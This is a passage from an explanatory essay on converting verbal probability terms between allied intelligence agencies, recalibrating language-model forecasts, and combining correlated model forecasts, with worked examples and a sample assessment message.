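An agency without curves for an ally's writers could treat the official ranges as flat curves, with a value of 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Matching terms by the area between their curves can then produce a tie. The British "highly likely" (about 80–90%) differs by 20 points of area from both NATO's "likely" (60–90%) and NATO's "highly likely" (above 90%), and its midpoint is 10 points from each of theirs. A program that broke the tie at random would choose NATO's "highly likely" half the time, although that term excludes almost everything the British writer could have meant. Pairing terms by overlap avoids this error, because the British range shares 10 points with NATO's "likely" and none with its "highly likely".

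Dhami found that analysts do not always follow the official ranges, so an accurate translation would need curves from the ally's own analysts, updated as staff changed. Curves averaged over a whole service might be good enough for close allies such as Canada and Britain, whose analysts Ho and colleagues studied.

Even a perfect translator cannot recover the original figure. Budescu and Karelitz found a typical difference of about 10 points between the peak of a person's curve for a phrase and the numbers that person gave to the same circles. An ally who had the analyst's personal curve for "unlikely" might therefore still be that far from the model's 0.42. Translation also does not settle disagreements about evidence. Budescu and Karelitz give the example of anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists, who would judge the same study differently whatever words they used. Participants in the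 experiments could all see how much of the circle was shaded, whereas the true probability that a government will close a port cannot be observed.

A newer method uses outcomes as well as readers' interpretations. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represented each phrase as a probability distribution, so that "maybe" could be a distribution centred on 50%. They based the distributions for medical phrases on a survey of radiologists. They then compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on more detailed CT scans of the same patients, which they treated as the truth. Software found the set of phrase replacements that would most improve calibration. For fluid in the lungs, it recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". Such replacements reduced calibration error on reports that had not been used to find them.

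The method often prescribes replacements as proportions, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". This makes sense for a hospital that wants to improve a year of reports, but an official with one report about one port would get a word chosen partly at random. Intelligence agencies also seldom have a test, like a CT scan, that shows within days who was right.

### Recalibrating a model's figure

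If an agency has a model's number, it can correct the number itself. A common rule uses the logit, or log-odds, of a probability, which is logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The corrected probability *p*′ is given by

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*)

where *a* and *b* come from the source's scored record. A value of *b* below 1 pulls estimates towards 50% and corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 corrects underconfidence. A positive *a* raises every estimate, and a negative one lowers every estimate.

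Suppose *a* = 0, *b* = 0.6, and the model outputs a probability of 0.80. The odds are 4 to 1, so the logit is ln 4, or about 1.386. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.832, which corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1 and a probability of about 0.70. The same rule changes other probabilities by different amounts.

| Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
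| 0.97 | 0.89 |

The port estimate rises by only three points, but that puts it just above 0.45, so the American term changes from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

The *a* term matters when a source tends to overestimate the chance of one answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. With *a* = −0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the port's 0.42 would become 0.38 instead of 0.45.

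The right values of *a* and *b* vary widely between sources. For the officials Friedman surveyed, they would be about −0.24 and 0.24, which turns the officials' 90% into 57% and their 10% into 32%. The Canadian analysts' 90% should have been about 99%, which requires a *b* of about 2.1 if *a* is 0. Even students judging shaded circles needed individual corrections. Budescu and Karelitz found that half of them gave numbers too close to 50%, about a third were almost perfectly calibrated, and the rest were too extreme. These habits were stable in the two experiments that repeated the task.

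Recalibration can greatly reduce the errors in a language model's probabilities without making them informative. Wang, Lam and colleagues asked three models, now out of date, for the probability that their answers were right. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They fitted a logistic correction to half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The last column shows the Brier score that a model would have earned by always giving its overall share of right answers as its probability.

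| Model | Share right | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0.52 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 0.42 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 0.50 → 0.12 | 0.46 → 0.19 | 0.20 |

After correction, the models' figures were barely better than a constant.

A rule for correcting a model's stated probabilities also has to match the kind of question. GPT-4o was right 72% of the time on a set of science questions, with a calibration error of 0.18, and 30% of the time on TruthfulQA. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated probability was about 0.90 on the science questions and about 0.82 on TruthfulQA. Multiplying stated probabilities by 0.8 would correct the first average to 0.72 but lower the second only to 0.66, more than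 twice the true rate.

The record also has to match the model version. Wang and Zhang caution that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication instead of the model's knowledge, and a supplier can change that style in an update without changing the knowledge. Suppose an agency asks a new version 200 questions with 90-day deadlines during its first three months of use. The last outcomes arrive after six months, and if the supplier replaces the model then, the completed record no longer applies to the version in use. Reusing the old questions might only test the replacement's recall of the outcomes.

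Secrecy makes such a record even harder to share. The list of questions would show an ally what the agency was worried about, and the outcomes might show what it had learned. The agency could share only *a*, *b* and the number of scored forecasts, but then the ally would have to take them on trust. The ally also needs to know whether the agency has already applied the rule. If both apply it, the 0.80 that should become 0.70 ends up at 0.62.

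### When two allies use the same model

Suppose Washington and London each tell Oslo that an event has a probability of 0.80. If Oslo started at even odds and the two reports were independent, each report would multiply the odds by 4, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. But if both allies put the same documents into the same model, the second report adds no information and the probability is still 0.80.

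The gap can be much larger when the starting probability is low. Suppose ports close in 10% of comparable disputes, and new evidence raised each ally's estimate to 0.42. The odds rose from about 0.11 to 0.72, a factor of 6.5. If the allies had separate evidence, Oslo should apply that factor twice, which gives about 0.83. Two reports of "unlikely" on the American scale would then justify "very likely". If both allies relied on the same evidence and the same model, the right figure is 0.42. Oslo cannot choose between 0.83 and 0.42 without knowing what evidence and model each report relied on.

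Using different companies' models doesn't solve the problem. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. The correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training. These figures probably overstate how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even forecasters with unrelated mistakes would show some correlation.

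Multiple-choice tests can show whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As allies move to better models, agreement between their models may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

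Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. For *k* sources whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent sources is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

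Kohli's formula was made for votes, but it gives a rough idea of how Oslo should combine two reports of 0.80. The combined odds in the table are the 4 to 1 odds from a single report, raised to the power of the equivalent number of independent reports.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent reports | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same model, same documents) | 1 | 0.80 |
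| 0.77 (Spiro's three models) | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 (typical human forecasters) | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 |

If Oslo had scored records for both models, it wouldn't have to guess how to combine their forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that multiply each model's logit by a weight learned from past forecasts and add the results. Weights that sum to 2 treat two models as independent, and weights that sum to 1 average them. The paper also tested a simpler weighted sum of the probabilities. In 11 of 16 groups of models on ForecastBench, at least one pair of weaker models combined this simpler way matched or beat the best single model. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so luck may explain some of these results. Adding more models did not consistently help.

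A second model is therefore worth having when it differs from the first. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.94, and combining them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 ranked only third for accuracy on its own, but dropping it from the best team of models reduced the team's accuracy far more than dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. This is because the squared error of an average forecast exactly equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from that average. Averaging two reports of 0.42 gains nothing, while averaging 0.30 and 0.54 also gives 0.42 but has a squared error 0.0144 lower than the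 average of the two reports' squared errors.

This problem gets worse when agencies send words instead of numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports that people treat two forecasts of 60% as 60%, but two forecasts of "likely" as "very likely". An official in Oslo who read "likely" from both allies might therefore move towards 0.94 without calculating it, even if one model had written both reports. Given two numbers, the official would probably average them, which is right if the reports repeat the same forecast but too cautious if they rest on independent evidence.

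Human analysts' estimates are not necessarily independent, because the analysts may have consulted the same model. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The public forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an influence.

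### The port estimate as a full message

To let an ally do all of this, a message would have to include more than a word for the probability. The following example, including the model's record, is invented.

> We estimate a 42% chance (range 28–56%) that the government will close the port to commercial shipping for at least 48 hours between 1 March and 29 May. This is "unlikely" on the US scale (20–45%) and an "even chance" on NATO's (40–60%). We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on two press reports and one diplomatic conversation, all from before 20 February. The starting point was 10%, the share of comparable disputes in which a port closed within 90 days. Model M-17, version 3, produced the figure, and an analyst checked the sources. The model's inputs included no allied assessments. On 212 earlier questions about closures and blockades, this version had a Brier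 score of 0.17. Forecasting the average rate every time would have scored 0.21. Of its 48 forecasts between 35% and 50%, 20 came true, and the range above reflects the size of that sample. We applied no correction to the model's figure.

The range reflects the sample size. If the true rate is 42%, the share of 48 forecasts that comes true will usually fall within 14 points of it. Without that explanation, a reader could mistake the range for the definition of a probability word or for the variation in the model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

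| Part left out | What the ally loses |
|---|---|
| Number | An average reader of "unlikely" infers about 29%, and nobody can recalibrate or combine a word |
| Range | The ally can't see that the record would also fit a rate of 30% or 55% |
| Name of the scale | A British reader assumes about 25–35%, which excludes the estimate |
| Basis and starting point | The ally can't tell whether two reports of 42% should stay at 42% or become 83% |
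| Model and version | The ally can't see that its own estimate came from the same model, or choose the right correction |
| Record and correction | The ally has to accept the figure on trust, ignore it, or risk correcting it twice |

The probability word, such as "likely", adds the least to the message, since readers in the experiments understood a numerical range about as well without it. It stays because agencies' rules require it. Naming the scale it comes from is easy, since the UK government and ODNI both publish theirs.

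The message is well over 100 words long, but a minister will want one sentence. The opening sentence can serve that purpose, with the rest in an annex, but a model that summarises the report may drop or reword the annex. Agencies could reduce this risk by putting the number, dates, scale, model and record in fixed fields that software copies without rewriting.

Disclosure is harder, because an adversary who learned which model an agency used could test false reports on its own copy until it found ones that moved the estimate. To protect its methods, an American agency may already omit even the notice that AI was involved. If allies kept a joint register that gave each model version a single code, such as "M-17", two agencies could see that they had used the same model without telling every reader who made it. Reference numbers could likewise show that they had used the same document, but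 only if both agencies file it under the same number. An agency that refuses to share reference numbers could still say whether its estimate drew on the ally's reporting.

A full message might also give the figure false authority. A record of 212 forecasts looks like a guarantee, but it covers past disputes, and this government may be behaving in a new way or planting documents. The range of 28–56% reflects only the limited size of the record, so it would be just as narrow if every source were forged. Readers might instead ignore the record, as people in the aircraft survey mostly ignored being told that an algorithm had been tested extensively. No one appears to have tested a message like this on allied officials, so it is unclear which reaction would be more common.
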